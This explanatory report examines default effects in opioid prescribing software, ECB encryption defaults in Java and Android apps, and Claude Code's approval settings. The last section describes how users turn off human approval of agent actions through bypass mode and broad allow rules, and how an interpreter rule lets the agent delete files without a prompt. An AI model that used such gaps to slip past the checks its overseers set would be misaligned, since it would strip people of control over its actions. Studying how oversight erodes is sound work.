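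A fictitious case would allow a better test. Researchers could give Probst and colleagues' six patients to first-year medical students, residents and senior paediatricians, and randomise which boxes are already ticked in each group. The results would need careful interpretation, since first-year students may keep the ticks simply because they don't know which tests to order.

Comparing attendings with residents has a related weakness, because the two groups differ in more than knowledge. They may see different patients, work at different speeds and answer to different people. Some residents told Chua and colleagues that the attending often decided how many opioids a patient should get. If a resident keeps a default because the attending approves of it, the choice isn't evidence about the resident's own judgement.

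### Is following the default a mistake?

It is sensible for a physician to keep a default if the person who set it knows more than she does about the right number of tablets, as in Altmann and colleagues' model. A surgeon's medical training covers how opioids work and when they are dangerous, but not necessarily how many tablets a 16-year-old will need after a tonsillectomy.

Chua and colleagues at the University of Michigan asked patients aged 12 to 25 how many doses they had taken after their operation, then lowered the default from 30 doses to 12, which would be enough for most patients. Compared with a control group, the share of prescriptions for exactly 12 doses rose by 45 percentage points, and the number of doses fell by 29%. Patients did not report worse pain control or seek more care for pain.

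The researchers later interviewed 16 of the surgeons (11 residents and 5 attendings). None had noticed the new default, including those who had prescribed 12 doses, and several of that group wrongly believed that it had not affected their prescriptions. Like the financially literate people in Mrkva and colleagues' studies, the surgeons had little sense of their own susceptibility to defaults.

Physicians said they followed the defaults partly because they trusted them and partly because overriding them took effort. One resident said, "We're very hardwired to believe Epic," referring to the company that makes the software. Another trusted that the people who created the order set had used data. A third said surgeons hurrying between cases would not override anything.

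That trust had good results at Michigan, but physicians also followed defaults that had much less justification. The Memphis hospital had chosen 20 tablets to speed up prescribing. In Montoy's experiment, the number was random, although the prescribers didn't know this. Kit Delgado, an emergency physician quoted by George, had found in a national survey that 10% of emergency departments had a default of 30 tablets, which he called "way too high". A resident at Michigan had also seen obviously wrong defaults, some far too large and others for a single dose.

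So the physicians' trust in the software was reasonable as a general policy, but they did not reliably tell well-founded default numbers from arbitrary ones. They may not have been able to, since a form shows 12 or 20 the same way whether the number comes from patient data or a guess.

#### When the default does not suit the patient

Physicians seem to catch the worst mistakes in default orders. Ansher, Ariely and colleagues (2014), in *Better Medicine by Default*, gave 45 residents three written cases and randomly assigned them order sets with the items either ticked or unticked. Residents with ticked items ordered more unnecessary items, and those with unticked items left out more necessary ones. The Center for Advanced Hindsight's summary of the study, also titled *Better Medicine by Default*, reports that residents overrode wrong defaults when a mistake would have had extreme consequences,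 but often left them alone when the risk was low.

This is a sensible way for a busy physician to divide her attention, though three written cases are a small sample of the dangerous mistakes a default might cause. But harmless-looking items add up. An unnecessary blood test does little damage to one child, but a hospital that ticks every test pays $70 more for each admission. In Memphis, prescribing nearly three fewer tablets per prescription reduced the total by about 3,200 tablets in four months.

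A default that is too low can also hurt patients, and the evidence on this is mixed. Chiu and colleagues found no change in refills after the cut from 30 to 12. In the seven hospitals that went from 12 to 8, the share of patients who got a refill rose from 23.2% to 25.5%, which suggests some had received too little. Montoy and colleagues did not track untreated pain or return visits.

In the Bronx, the lower default did not significantly change reorders, emergency visits or hospital admissions overall. However, it raised reorders by 4.8 percentage points and emergency visits by 1.7 points among patients on stronger opioids, relative to those on weaker ones. The increase in emergency visits is considerable, because only 2–3% of patients in the study visited an emergency department within 30 days.

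Bachhuber and colleagues had not expected the extra emergency visits, and suggest that some patients may have come back because of undertreated pain. The analysis was exploratory and covered only visits to their own medical centre. But if the explanation is right, prescribers did not raise the count often enough for the patients who needed more, even though they only had to type a different number.

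## Why do developers keep insecure defaults in cryptographic libraries?

Many developers keep insecure defaults in cryptographic libraries because they don't know they are making a choice. In the best-documented case, a programmer uses Java's encryption functions, gets weak encryption by default, and sees nothing wrong when the program runs. Practice with the library does not seem to prevent this. Knowledge of cryptography probably helps, but studies of developers have mostly measured practice instead.

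A default in a cryptographic library may control something that never appears in the developer's code, whereas a physician who keeps a default of 20 tablets can at least see the number on the screen.

### What Java does with a request for "AES"

A cryptographic library is ready-made code for tasks such as encryption, which programmers use because writing their own is difficult and risky. To encrypt data in Java, a language in which programmers have written many Android apps, a developer first names a cipher. A common choice is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard:

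`Cipher.getInstance("AES")`

AES is a good cipher, but it encrypts only 16 bytes at a time. For anything longer, the program also needs a mode, which is a procedure for applying the cipher to each block in turn. A developer can name the mode by writing `"AES/CBC/PKCS5Padding"`, where CBC is the mode and PKCS5Padding determines how the program fills up the final block. Only the cipher's name is required, and if the developer leaves out the mode, Java and Android use ECB.

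ECB encrypts every block separately with the same key. If *M*ᵢ is a block of the message and *E* is encryption with the key *K*, the encrypted block is

*C*ᵢ = *E*(*K*, *M*ᵢ)

Equal blocks of text therefore produce equal blocks of ciphertext, the encrypted output. CBC avoids this by mixing each block with the previous block of ciphertext before encrypting it:

*C*ᵢ = *E*(*K*, *M*ᵢ ⊕ *C*ᵢ₋₁)

The symbol ⊕ means comparing two blocks bit by bit and writing a 1 wherever they differ. The first block has no predecessor, so the program mixes it with a random block called an initialization vector (IV).

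Take a diary app that encrypts one 16-character entry each day. The table shows the start of each encrypted entry, with invented values:

| | Entry | Encrypted with ECB | Encrypted with CBC and a new random IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Felt fine today. | 8F1C… | 51B7… |
| Tuesday | Could not sleep. | 3AD0… | E20A… |
| Wednesday | Could not sleep. | 3AD0… | 09C4… |
| Thursday | Felt fine today. | 8F1C… | B63E… |

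A thief who copies the ECB version of the diary can't read it, but can see that the entries for Tuesday and Wednesday match, as do those for Monday and Thursday. If the thief then learns that the owner slept badly on Tuesday, they also know that the owner slept badly on Wednesday. The CBC version doesn't show which entries match.

Cryptographers express the same weakness as a game, which Egele, Brumley and colleagues (2013) apply to ECB in *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications*. An attacker writes two messages of equal length. Someone else tosses a coin to choose one, encrypts it and returns the result, and the attacker has to say which message was encrypted. If the scheme is secure, the attacker can do no better than guess. But the attacker can win every time against ECB by submitting one message made of two identical blocks and another made of two different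 blocks, because only the first produces two matching blocks of ciphertext.

ECB is commonly considered safe when each message fits in one block and no two messages are the same. A random key or a random number may meet these conditions, but a diary or a list of passwords usually does not.

### Why the program seems to work

Developers normally test encryption by encrypting something, decrypting it and checking that the original comes back. ECB passes this test. The ciphertext looks like gibberish, and the program runs fast with no error messages. To notice the problem, a developer would have to encrypt repetitive text and compare the blocks, which few would think of doing unless they already knew ECB's flaw.

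In 2013, Egele and colleagues found that the documentation for Java's cipher class stated that developers could request a mode, but not that they would get ECB if they didn't. To learn this, developers had to experiment, search the internet or read the encryption software's source code.

Developers can't learn much from practice when they don't see whether their choices were secure. Roth and colleagues' participants abandoned a protective default because they saw the result of every choice. A developer who has used `"AES"` a hundred times has seen it work each time, but that doesn't show whether the encryption was secure.

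### ECB in 11,748 Android apps

Egele and colleagues measured how often this happened. They downloaded 145,095 apps from Google's app store between May and July 2012 and excluded those that used no cryptography, or used it only inside 11 common libraries. They built a program called CryptoLint to check the code of the remaining apps for violations of six rules, and it finished analyzing 11,748 of them.

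| Rule | Apps that broke it |
|---|---|
| Do not encrypt with ECB | 7,656 |
| Do not write the encryption key into the app | 3,644 |
| Do not use a predictable IV with CBC | 1,932 |
| When turning a password into a key, repeat the calculation at least 1,000 times | 1,636 |
| Do not start the secure random number generator from a fixed value | 1,629 |
| When turning a password into a key, do not always add the same extra data (the "salt") | 1,574 |

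In total, 10,327 apps (88%) broke at least one rule. Of the 7,656 that used ECB, 5,656 specified only a cipher and got ECB by default, while the other 2,000 specified ECB explicitly.

With ECB as the default, 65% of the apps used it. If Android had defaulted to a secure mode instead, and every developer had written the same code, only the 2,000 apps (17%) that explicitly specified ECB would have used it. By this rough estimate, the default effect was 48 percentage points, compared with an average of 27 in the 2019 meta-analysis.

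The true effect was probably smaller, because the same code would not always have run. A program can decrypt an ECB message with the key alone, but a CBC message also requires the IV. Developers who got an error would have looked for a fix, and some would have found advice to use ECB. Olaiya and Nadkarni (2025), in *From base cases to backdoors*, describe how experienced users of the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow recommended ECB or CBC, as more convenient, to people struggling to encrypt large files with a secure mode called GCM.

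#### Safe defaults that developers overrode

Android's library also had good defaults, but many developers overrode them. When a developer asked for CBC and did not supply an IV, the software generated a random one, yet 1,932 apps supplied a constant IV. Java's secure random number generator can generate its own starting value, but 1,629 apps gave it a fixed one.

A likely reason for the constant IVs is that a random IV takes extra work, since the program has to store it with each message to decrypt it later. A constant IV written into the code avoids this work, and the test still passes. A random IV is therefore a protective default, like the one Roth and colleagues' participants abandoned.

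These developers kept an insecure default that caused no trouble but rejected the random IV, a secure default that did. Avoiding effort explains this better than trusting the library's choices, since developers who treated its defaults as advice should have kept the random IV too.

### The developer may not have written the request

Apps usually include libraries written by other people, for example to show advertisements or take payments. If one of these libraries uses ECB, so does every app that contains it, even though the app's developer didn't choose it.

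*Source Attribution of Cryptographic API Misuse in Android Applications* (Muslukhov, Boshmaf and Beznosov, 2018) checked 132,590 apps from 2012, 2015 and 2016 against six rules for using cryptographic APIs, and traced each violation to a library or to the app's own code. Among the 2016 apps with violations, 89.5% had violations only in library code. Fixing the most common offending library would have removed all violations from 50,015 of these apps, or 56%.

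The apps from 2012 came from Egele and colleagues' collection. That collection excluded apps whose only cryptography was in 11 common libraries, yet libraries were still the sole source of violations in 70% of the apps that had any. The 88% figure and the estimated default effect of 48 points therefore describe apps, not developers, since one library author's oversight may have appeared in thousands of apps.

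Libraries can't explain the whole pattern, though, because app developers did worse when they wrote the request themselves:

| | 2012 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Apps that used ECB | 77% | 30% |
| Relevant requests that used ECB, in libraries | 52% | 26% |
| Relevant requests that used ECB, in apps' own code | 63% | 47% |
| Apps that used CBC with a constant IV | 32% | 96% |
| Apps with at least one violation | 94.5% | 92.4% |

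ECB became much less common within four years, but nearly half of the relevant requests in apps' own code still used it. The share of apps with at least one violation hardly changed, because constant IVs and constant keys became more common as ECB declined.

The study also can't show what the developers knew. A request for `"AES"` looks the same whether the developer had never heard of modes, had heard of them and trusted Java's default, or was copying an example from a website.

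### Violations that do no harm

A program that searches for forbidden patterns can't easily detect why a developer used them. In 2016, Google's own library for connecting apps to its app store was responsible for 56% of the flagged apps. Muslukhov and colleagues inspected the library by hand and found that it used a constant key and a constant IV to disguise part of its own code rather than to protect data. They called such cases functional false positives. The library was absent from the 2012 apps, so it probably accounts for much of the rise in constant IVs.

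Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *Towards Precise Reporting of Cryptographic Misuses*, examined this problem more closely. They ran two detectors on 3,489 open-source Android apps and a third on firmware, the built-in software of devices such as routers. One of the Android detectors produced 57 alarms about AES in ECB mode without padding. Of these, 22 were harmless or unavoidable:

- In five cases, the programmers were building a more secure mode. Every mode needs the bare cipher as an ingredient, and Java has no separate way to request it, so they asked for ECB and applied it one block at a time.
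- In the other 17, Bitcoin wallets were following a published standard for encrypting private keys, which also needs the bare cipher.

Two more alarms came from apps that had to use ECB to open encrypted PDF files. In the firmware, 140 of 566 ECB alarms were similarly harmless. At these rates, between a quarter and two-fifths of ECB alarms might not require a fix.

This objection applies more to developers who named ECB than to those who got it by default. Someone building another mode from single blocks has a reason to write `"AES/ECB/NoPadding"`, since padding would get in the way, but it's harder to think of a good reason to write `"AES"` and let Java choose the mode and padding. Chen and colleagues don't give a separate rate for requests that don't name a mode, but the 5,656 apps that received ECB by default probably include fewer harmless cases than the 2,000 that named it.

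Hazhirpasand, Ghafari and Nierstrasz (2020), in *Java Cryptography Uses in the Wild*, estimated that 85% of the cryptography uses they examined in open-source Java projects were misuses, and reported the problems to the projects' maintainers. The replies persuaded the researchers that not every misuse was severe and that severity depended on what the code was for. Maintainers also tended to overlook misuses in third-party code they had included, and the official documentation seldom warned of the dangers.

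Some of the violations were exploitable in practice. Egele and colleagues examined a game with at least 50 million installations that encrypted its network traffic with a key stored in the app. They extracted the key and read the traffic. They used the same method to read Google passwords stored by a bookmark manager. Both apps also used ECB, but it was the exposed keys that allowed the researchers to decrypt the data.

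### Does experience help?

*The Impact of Developer Experience in Using Java Cryptography* (Hazhirpasand, Ghafari and colleagues, 2019) examined 2,324 open-source Java projects to test whether practice teaches developers to avoid these mistakes. If it does, developers who have written more cryptographic code should write a larger share of it securely. A detector classified each use of Java's cryptographic library as secure or insecure, and the project's records showed who had last changed that line. Of 1,578 developers, 440 had written only secure lines, 647 only insecure ones, and 491 a mixture.

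The researchers measured experience in four ways: how many such lines a developer had written, how many parts of the library they had used, how many projects they had worked on, and how many days they had contributed. More active developers had written more lines of both kinds, secure and insecure, but the share of secure lines did not clearly rise with any measure.

That conclusion partly depends on how one treats the least active developers. Those with only two to four lines had a significantly different share of secure code from the rest, and more than half of them had no secure lines. The researchers set this difference aside because, with so few lines, a single one can change a developer's share from 0% to 50%. This is reasonable, but people may still improve somewhat at the beginning and then stop. The study also relied on a detector without checking whether its alarms were correct,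 so some of the experienced developers' lines that it flagged as insecure may have been harmless.

*A Longitudinal and Retrospective Study on How Developers Misuse Cryptography* (Braga and Dahab, 2017) tracked the 24 developers who contributed most to discussions of cryptography on two online forums between 2011 and 2015. One forum was about cryptography in Java and the other was about Android programming. Nearly all of the developers were chosen because they answered other people's questions. A cryptography expert read their posts and recorded every misuse that appeared or that a good answer should have prevented. The researchers then divided each developer's time on the forum into five phases, from newcomer to veteran.

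Developers on the Java forum got better at complex tasks like managing keys and designing systems, but simple mistakes (such as using a weak cipher or mode) became more frequent per post. On the Android forum, overall misuse became more frequent per post, although the rate of complex mistakes stayed about the same.

Braga and Dahab conclude that developers can learn to use a cryptographic library without learning cryptography. The most active Java developer they studied wrote 36 posts in two and a half years, and insecure defaults came up in this developer's second, fourth and fifth phases. The most active Android developer wrote 29 posts in nearly four years and was still involved in discussions with insecure defaults for AES at the end.

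The sample of 24 people is small, and the measure is indirect. Veterans may take on harder questions than newcomers, and the faulty code in a discussion may belong to the person who asked. But the explanation is plausible, because people come to these forums when their program doesn't run, and they thank whoever gets it running. An answer that uses ECB can get the program running as well as a secure one, so neither person finds out that it was insecure.

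#### Programming skill and cryptographic knowledge

Programming in Java for years doesn't teach developers what is wrong with ECB, but a first-year cryptography student who has never written Java may know.

The Java study's four measures of experience reflect how much cryptographic code people have written, and the forum study measured how long they have spent discussing it. Neither study tested the developers' knowledge of cryptography or compared trained cryptographers with other programmers on the same task. The two studies are therefore good evidence that practice without useful feedback teaches little, but only weak evidence about domain knowledge.

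Knowing the general ideas may not be enough to use a cryptographic library correctly. In a study that Hazhirpasand and colleagues summarise, Nadi and colleagues surveyed 11 developers who had asked about cryptography on Stack Overflow and 37 who had used Java's cryptographic library. They felt confident choosing the right concept, such as encryption or a digital signature, but had difficulty using some algorithms correctly. They found the library too low-level and preferred one organised around tasks, which would let them ask for an encrypted file and leave the details to specialists.

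An open-source password manager shows how much a conscientious developer may have to know. Egele and colleagues traced its code over two years:

1. The first version used AES in ECB mode. The developer added two random bytes to the start of each password, which suggests some awareness of the problem with repeated text. But this disguised only the first block, which held the two random bytes and the first 14 bytes of the password. Any later blocks were still encrypted the same way every time.
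2. A later version switched to CBC, but with a constant IV. The two random bytes remained, so two copies of the same password now had a 1 in 65,536 chance of producing the same ciphertext. This was a large improvement, though still short of the standard that cryptographers expect.
3. More recent versions generated a new IV each time, but with Java's ordinary random number generator, which is not designed for security.

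Each change the developer made improved the program but left more to fix. The developer needed to know only one fact about ECB to stop using it, but several about CBC to replace it properly.

In 2017 Yasemin Acar and colleagues published a user study comparing several cryptographic libraries. According to the 2019 Java study, they thought simplicity, clear documentation, secure defaults and secure example code would make such libraries easier to use. Muslukhov and colleagues report that the 2017 study found benefits in simpler libraries, but that developers still needed good documentation, examples and support for the features their task required. This may be why better defaults alone are not a complete solution.

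Cryptography experts seem to agree that developers shouldn't need to be experts themselves. For the doctoral thesis *The Bumpy Relationship of Developers and Cryptography*, Hazhirpasand (2022) asked some of the top 1% of Stack Overflow contributors on cryptography what would help developers. They suggested better learning materials, but also libraries that are hard to misuse.

### Unseen and visible defaults

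A default is visible if the person knows about it, as with the contribution rate on a pension form, and unseen otherwise. People who leave a visible default alone have accepted it in some sense, even if they were only in a hurry. A developer who writes `"AES"` without having heard of modes gets ECB by default but has not accepted it.

The usual explanations of default effects don't work well for defaults that developers don't notice. Adding a mode takes only a few keystrokes, so the effort of switching doesn't stop them, and they can't feel the loss of a mode they don't know they have. Endorsement fits a little better, since developers may trust a respected library to choose sensibly when they leave a detail out, much as surgeons told Chua and colleagues that they trusted their hospital's software. But these developers would be trusting the library as a whole, not a particular recommendation.

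Knowledge helps people judge whether a visible default is good, but when the default is unseen, they first need knowledge to realize that there is an option. Reading documentation carefully, a general technical skill, would help if the documentation mentioned the default. Java's did not in 2013, so this skill was of little use to someone who didn't already know what to look for. By comparison, a coding agent's approval setting, which determines what the agent may do without asking, is a visible default.

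#### Making the default visible

One way to help developers is to tell them about the default while they are working. Some time after Egele and colleagues' study, Android Studio, Google's program for writing Android apps, began to warn developers that "the default mode on android is ECB, which is insecure". Developers who saw the warning learned that modes existed, which one they had, and that it was a bad choice.

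Muslukhov and colleagues suggest that this warning may help explain why ECB declined between 2012 and 2016. Their figures are consistent with that, but they had no comparison group, and the decline was steeper in libraries than in apps' own code. Developers could also have heard about the problem in other ways, including through the publicity around the 2013 study. Gorski and colleagues' controlled experiment with 53 participants, which the 2019 Java study summarises, provides better evidence that advice works. Security advice from the library itself helped developers considerably.

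The Android Studio warning alerted developers to the ECB default but did not tell them everything they needed to know to replace it. Muslukhov and colleagues found that a cryptography forum was full of bad suggestions for getting rid of the message. A developer who knows little about cryptography may follow one of these suggestions and remove the warning while leaving the program insecure.

#### Developers who choose ECB knowingly

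Some developers use ECB even though they know about the alternatives. Olaiya and Nadkarni extracted 118,749 cipher requests from 20,508 Android apps, most of them companion apps for internet-connected devices, and analysed 3,599 by hand. A request for plain `"AES"` still defaulted to ECB, but other developers had made an extra effort to use it.

In 858 requests, the code displayed the name of the secure mode GCM but changed it to ECB at runtime by shifting the G back two letters and the M back eleven. In at least 15 other requests, the code hid the choice by encoding or encrypting it. In one of these, the code encrypted the string "AES/ECB/NoPadding" with AES in GCM mode, which shows that its author knew how to use GCM.

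Olaiya and Nadkarni suspect that many of these developers wanted to get past automatic checks or colleagues' code reviews, perhaps because ECB was faster or a deadline was close. They reported 161 apps to Google as possibly containing deliberate weaknesses. The 858 requests may come from far fewer developers, since one popular library could account for many of them. Still, the requests are clear evidence that making a default visible, or changing it, would not eliminate ECB.

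In a more ambiguous case, an app used GCM if a certain number was 2 or higher, and plain `"AES"` otherwise. Olaiya and Nadkarni take this to mean that the developer knew the difference and misused the library on purpose. But the number might be the version of a file. If the app had once encrypted files with ECB, it would still need ECB to read them.

#### Why the default has stayed the same

The need to read old files also makes the default hard to change. If Java began to treat `"AES"` as CBC or GCM, programs that relied on the old meaning could no longer decrypt data they had already encrypted. Egele and colleagues recognised in 2013 that compatibility with existing programs made it difficult to introduce new defaults, though they thought better defaults would prevent many mistakes. Java's default was still ECB in 2025.

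Individual developers have the same problem on a smaller scale. Before an app is released, replacing ECB means changing a line or two of code. Once users have stored data in the app, the developer also has to find that data, decrypt it and encrypt it again without losing any. By the time a developer learns about the default, replacing it may take a lot of effort, even though effort wasn't why they originally kept it.

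Egele and colleagues also proposed removing the default, so that a request for `"AES"` alone would fail and developers would have to name a mode. Among the most common AES requests in the apps they studied, 4,803 named no mode and so used ECB by default. Another 7,503 named a mode, and 818 of those (11%) named ECB. If the developers who named no mode had chosen in the same proportions, ECB's share of all these requests would have been 11% instead of 46%.

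Developers who specify an encryption mode probably know more about modes than those who accept the default, so their choices probably overstate how well the others would choose if a library required them to specify one. Some of the others would copy the first example that worked, and ECB examples are shorter because ECB needs no initialization vector. Requiring a choice would at least make every developer aware that there is one.

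## Do software engineers keep the default approval settings of coding agents?

Many software engineers don't keep the default approval settings. In June 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, showed a permission prompt by default before most actions, and the user had to approve the action before the agent carried it out. By then, 62% of Claude Code users had turned off at least some of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

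An engineer who keeps the default of manual approval has to answer one prompt after another, whereas a worker can keep a pension default by doing nothing. People who want to avoid effort should therefore keep the pension default but switch away from manual approval, so engineers who switch aren't necessarily resisting defaults.

### The choices a user has

A Claude Code user types a request, such as fixing a login page. The agent then reads files, edits them and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists the main approval settings:

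| Approval setting | What the agent may do without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual approval | Read files |
| Accept edits | Also edit files and run common file commands, such as making a folder |
| Bypass mode | Almost everything |
| Auto mode | Anything that a second AI model, which checks the agent's actions, does not block |

Manual approval was the default in Claude Code until August 2026, when Anthropic began to replace it with auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls manual approval a safe default, but says users couldn't start a large task and walk away, because the agent kept stopping to ask for approval.

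Users can also keep manual approval and add allow rules, which let one kind of action go ahead without a prompt. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of an agent that requests permission to run `npm test`, which runs a project's tests. The user can approve the command once, reject it, or approve it and choose "don't ask again for: npm test *". The last option saves an allow rule that also applies to later sessions on the same project. Users can also add rules directly to a settings file.

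The asterisk stands for any text, so a rule can be much broader than it looks. A rule for `npm test *` covers little besides running tests, while a rule for `python *` covers any Python program, including one the agent has just written. With the `python *` rule, the agent would still have to ask before deleting a folder with the usual command, but it could delete the same folder without asking by running a line of Python.

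Bypass mode removes nearly all approval prompts at once. Users turn it on by starting the agent with `--dangerously-skip-permissions` or by changing a settings file. Anthropic advises using it only in a container or virtual machine, a sealed-off environment where the agent can't damage the rest of the computer.

### Three figures from June 2026

Anthropic published three figures on how many people had moved away from manual approval:

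| Figure | What it counts | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| 49.5% | Active command-line users who had manually created an allow rule for shell commands | How many prompts the rule prevented |
| 62% | Users who had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | Whether they did so once or every day |
| 25% | Interactive sessions that began in bypass mode | How many people ran those sessions |

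These percentages can't be added together, because the same engineer may have written a rule, clicked "don't ask again" and started a session in bypass mode at different times. The first two figures add up to 111.5%, so if they describe the same population, at least 11.5% of users belong to both groups.

Between 62% and 100% of users must then have written an allow rule, clicked "don't ask again" or used bypass mode at least once. Some of the remaining users, who make up at most 38%, may have used accept edits or auto mode. But many of the users who did one of the first three things may still have approved most actions by hand, for example if they only clicked "don't ask again" once, for `npm test`.

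The 25% is a share of sessions, not people, so frequent users have more influence on it. Suppose 10 people run 30 sessions each and always start in bypass mode, while 90 people run 10 sessions each and never do. Then 300 of the 1,200 sessions (25%) start in bypass mode, although only 10% of the people use it. The figure would also be 25% if everyone started a quarter of their sessions in bypass mode.

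#### How broad the rules were

According to Anthropic, 5% had rules allowing any shell command, and another 43% had rules allowing interpreters, which are programs such as Python that run other code. Anthropic considers the two kinds of rule practically equivalent. Its wording doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with allow rules. In the first case, nearly everyone with an allow rule had one that let the agent do almost anything. In the second, about 24% of all users had such a rule.

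It also reports that the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Part of that growth may be automatic, because an allow rule stays in the settings file until someone deletes it. The share of people who had ever written a rule would tend to rise even if their attitudes to prompts never changed.

Anthropic published these figures when it announced the new default, and they supported its argument that manual approval was not working well. The figures cover all Claude Code users, not just software engineers. People in computing jobs are the largest occupational group, but accountants, designers and managers use it too, and Anthropic did not report approval settings by occupation.

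#### Settings files on GitHub

A study from outside Anthropic also found many broad rules. UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub, a website for sharing code. It counted how many files contained each rule:

| What the file let the agent do without asking | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Search for files with the `find` command | 29.0% |
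| Delete files | 22.2% |
| Exchange data with any website using the `curl` command | 21.3% |
| Upload code changes to a shared project | 19.7% |
| Run any Python program | 14.5% |

Only 1.1% of the files contained a deny rule, which forbids an action outright. One reason may be that the agent suggests allow rules, while users have to think of deny rules themselves. UpGuard explains that when a user keeps approving similar commands, Claude Code offers to stop asking, and the rule it proposes may cover every use of a command. Users who accept the suggestion give up manual approval for the commands the rule covers, but the software has set the rule's scope.

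UpGuard also argues that many people who allowed `find` did not realise that it can run other programs, but it did not ask them. Current versions of Claude Code prompt for that use of `find` even when a rule allows the command. The sample may be unusual, since developers normally keep these files private and those who publish them may be less careful than average. Some developers may also keep their deny rules in a different file.

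### Changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared Claude Code users who had signed up after 19 September 2025 by the number of sessions they had completed. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (around 750 sessions) |
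| Turns that the user interrupted | About 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic's explanation is that people come to trust the agent and supervise it differently. New users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic adds that the default may account for part of the pattern. Everyone started with manual approval, and some users who wanted to give the agent more independence took a while to change the setting.

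#### Who is still there after 750 sessions

The pattern could also arise without anyone switching to automatic approval over time, if people who dislike the prompts stop using the agent. Suppose that 100 people sign up. Twenty turn on automatic approval straight away, 80 approve actions by hand, and nobody changes the setting later. All 20 who use automatic approval reach their 750th session, but only 30 of the other 80 do, because the rest get tired of the prompts and quit. The share of users with automatic approval rises from 20% at the start to 40% (20 out of 50) at the 750th session.

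In this example, people who approve by hand have to stay at three-eighths the rate of the others. That is a very large difference, so dropout is unlikely to explain the whole increase, but a smaller difference could explain part of it. Dropout could also explain part of the rise in interruptions, if people who are quick to stop and correct the agent get better results and stay longer.

The people who reached 750 sessions were also unusually heavy users. The study appeared five months after the earliest of them could have signed up, so they must have averaged about five sessions a day. People who use an agent that much save more time by turning off prompts, and many of them may have done so in their first week. To find out whether they did, Anthropic would have to follow the same people from their first session.

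Even if individual users did change, they may not have come to trust the agent more. Someone can quickly turn off prompts in a moment of impatience, and afterwards nothing reminds them to turn the prompts back on. Suppose that in each session a user with manual approval has a 1 in 2,400 chance of switching to automatic approval for good. Over 700 sessions, that alone would raise the share of users with automatic approval from 20% to 40%.

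#### What interruptions show

The rise in interruptions is some evidence that experienced users still pay attention. But users who approve each action by hand have less need to interrupt, because they can stop the agent by rejecting an action. Experienced users may also have longer turns, which would give them more opportunities to interrupt. If their turns contained 80% more actions, their interruption rate per action would be the same as new users'.

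Most interruptions also seem to be about the quality of the work. In Anthropic's analysis of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Preventing a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons.

Independent data show a somewhat lower interruption rate. *SWE-chat* (2026) collected coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish them, and found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. It does not compare new and experienced users, so it can't confirm the rise that Anthropic found. Users were much more likely to object after the agent had finished, which they did for about 46% of their requests. Objecting afterward works well for correcting a badly written function, but it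 is too late if the agent has deleted a database.

### Experts set off more actions per request

The February study measured experience, meaning how often people had used the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) measured something closer to domain knowledge, using about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model read each session and rated the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the agent to check, and whether they corrected the agent more often than it corrected them.

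By this measure, a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language is a beginner, while an accountant who has never used Python can be an expert if they know exactly which accounting rules a Python program must follow.

Each request led the agent to take about 5 actions in novice sessions and 12 in expert sessions. Some of this difference comes from the tasks, which may differ between novices and experts. After Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation, the month and the AI model, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. Four steps separate a novice from an expert, so the adjusted difference is about 40% (1.09⁴ = 1.41), much less than the unadjusted 140%.

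These numbers measure how much work people hand over with each request, not which approval setting they used. The averages would fit both an expert who gives one detailed instruction and then manually approves a dozen actions one by one, and a novice in bypass mode whose vague instruction leads to five actions and no approval prompts.

Manual approval can take more work when users delegate more. If every action needed approval, experts would face 12 prompts per request and novices 5. The real numbers are lower because reading files needs no approval, but experts probably still face more prompts. Anthropic hasn't published approval settings by expertise, so nobody outside the company can tell whether experts switch away from manual approval more often than novices. If they do, the reason might be that it interrupts them more.

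### A default that takes effort to keep

The effort explanation of default effects assumes that keeping the default is easier than leaving it. This is true of pensions and most of the other defaults that researchers have studied, but not of manual approval:

| Default | Effort of keeping it | Effort of leaving it | What people avoiding effort should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pension contribution rate | None | Fill in a form once | Keep it |
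| Tablet count in prescribing software | None | Type another number each time | Keep it |
| Random IV in Java's CBC encryption | Store the IV with every message | Write a constant into the code once | Leave it |
| Manual approval | Answer a prompt for most actions | Change a setting or click "don't ask again" | Leave it |

Suppose that answering an approval prompt takes 5 seconds and that finding and changing the setting takes 2 minutes. Changing the setting then saves time after 24 prompts. Anthropic says that developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, so they may reach that number in less than a day. Choosing "Don't ask again" saves time even sooner, because the option is on the prompt itself and takes no longer to choose than approving the action once.

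Answering an approval request takes an engineer seconds, and the agent stops working until it gets an answer. If it asks just after the engineer leaves for lunch, it may sit idle for an hour. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one engineer said that approving actions defeated the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

General technical skill makes it even easier to change the default settings. An engineer who edits settings files every day can quickly add an allow rule or look up the option for bypass mode.

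Once an engineer has chosen bypass mode, it is more like a pension default, because keeping it takes no effort and causes no trouble until something goes wrong. The same dislike of effort can therefore lead an engineer to turn off the prompts in the first week and leave them off for years.

#### People who know the risks leave too

OpenAI observed similar behaviour with its own coding agent, Codex. Codex asks for approval less often because by default it works freely inside a sandbox, an area with limited access to files and no access to the internet, and needs approval only to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of use within OpenAI, in which 720 out of 10,000 actions would have needed the user's approval.

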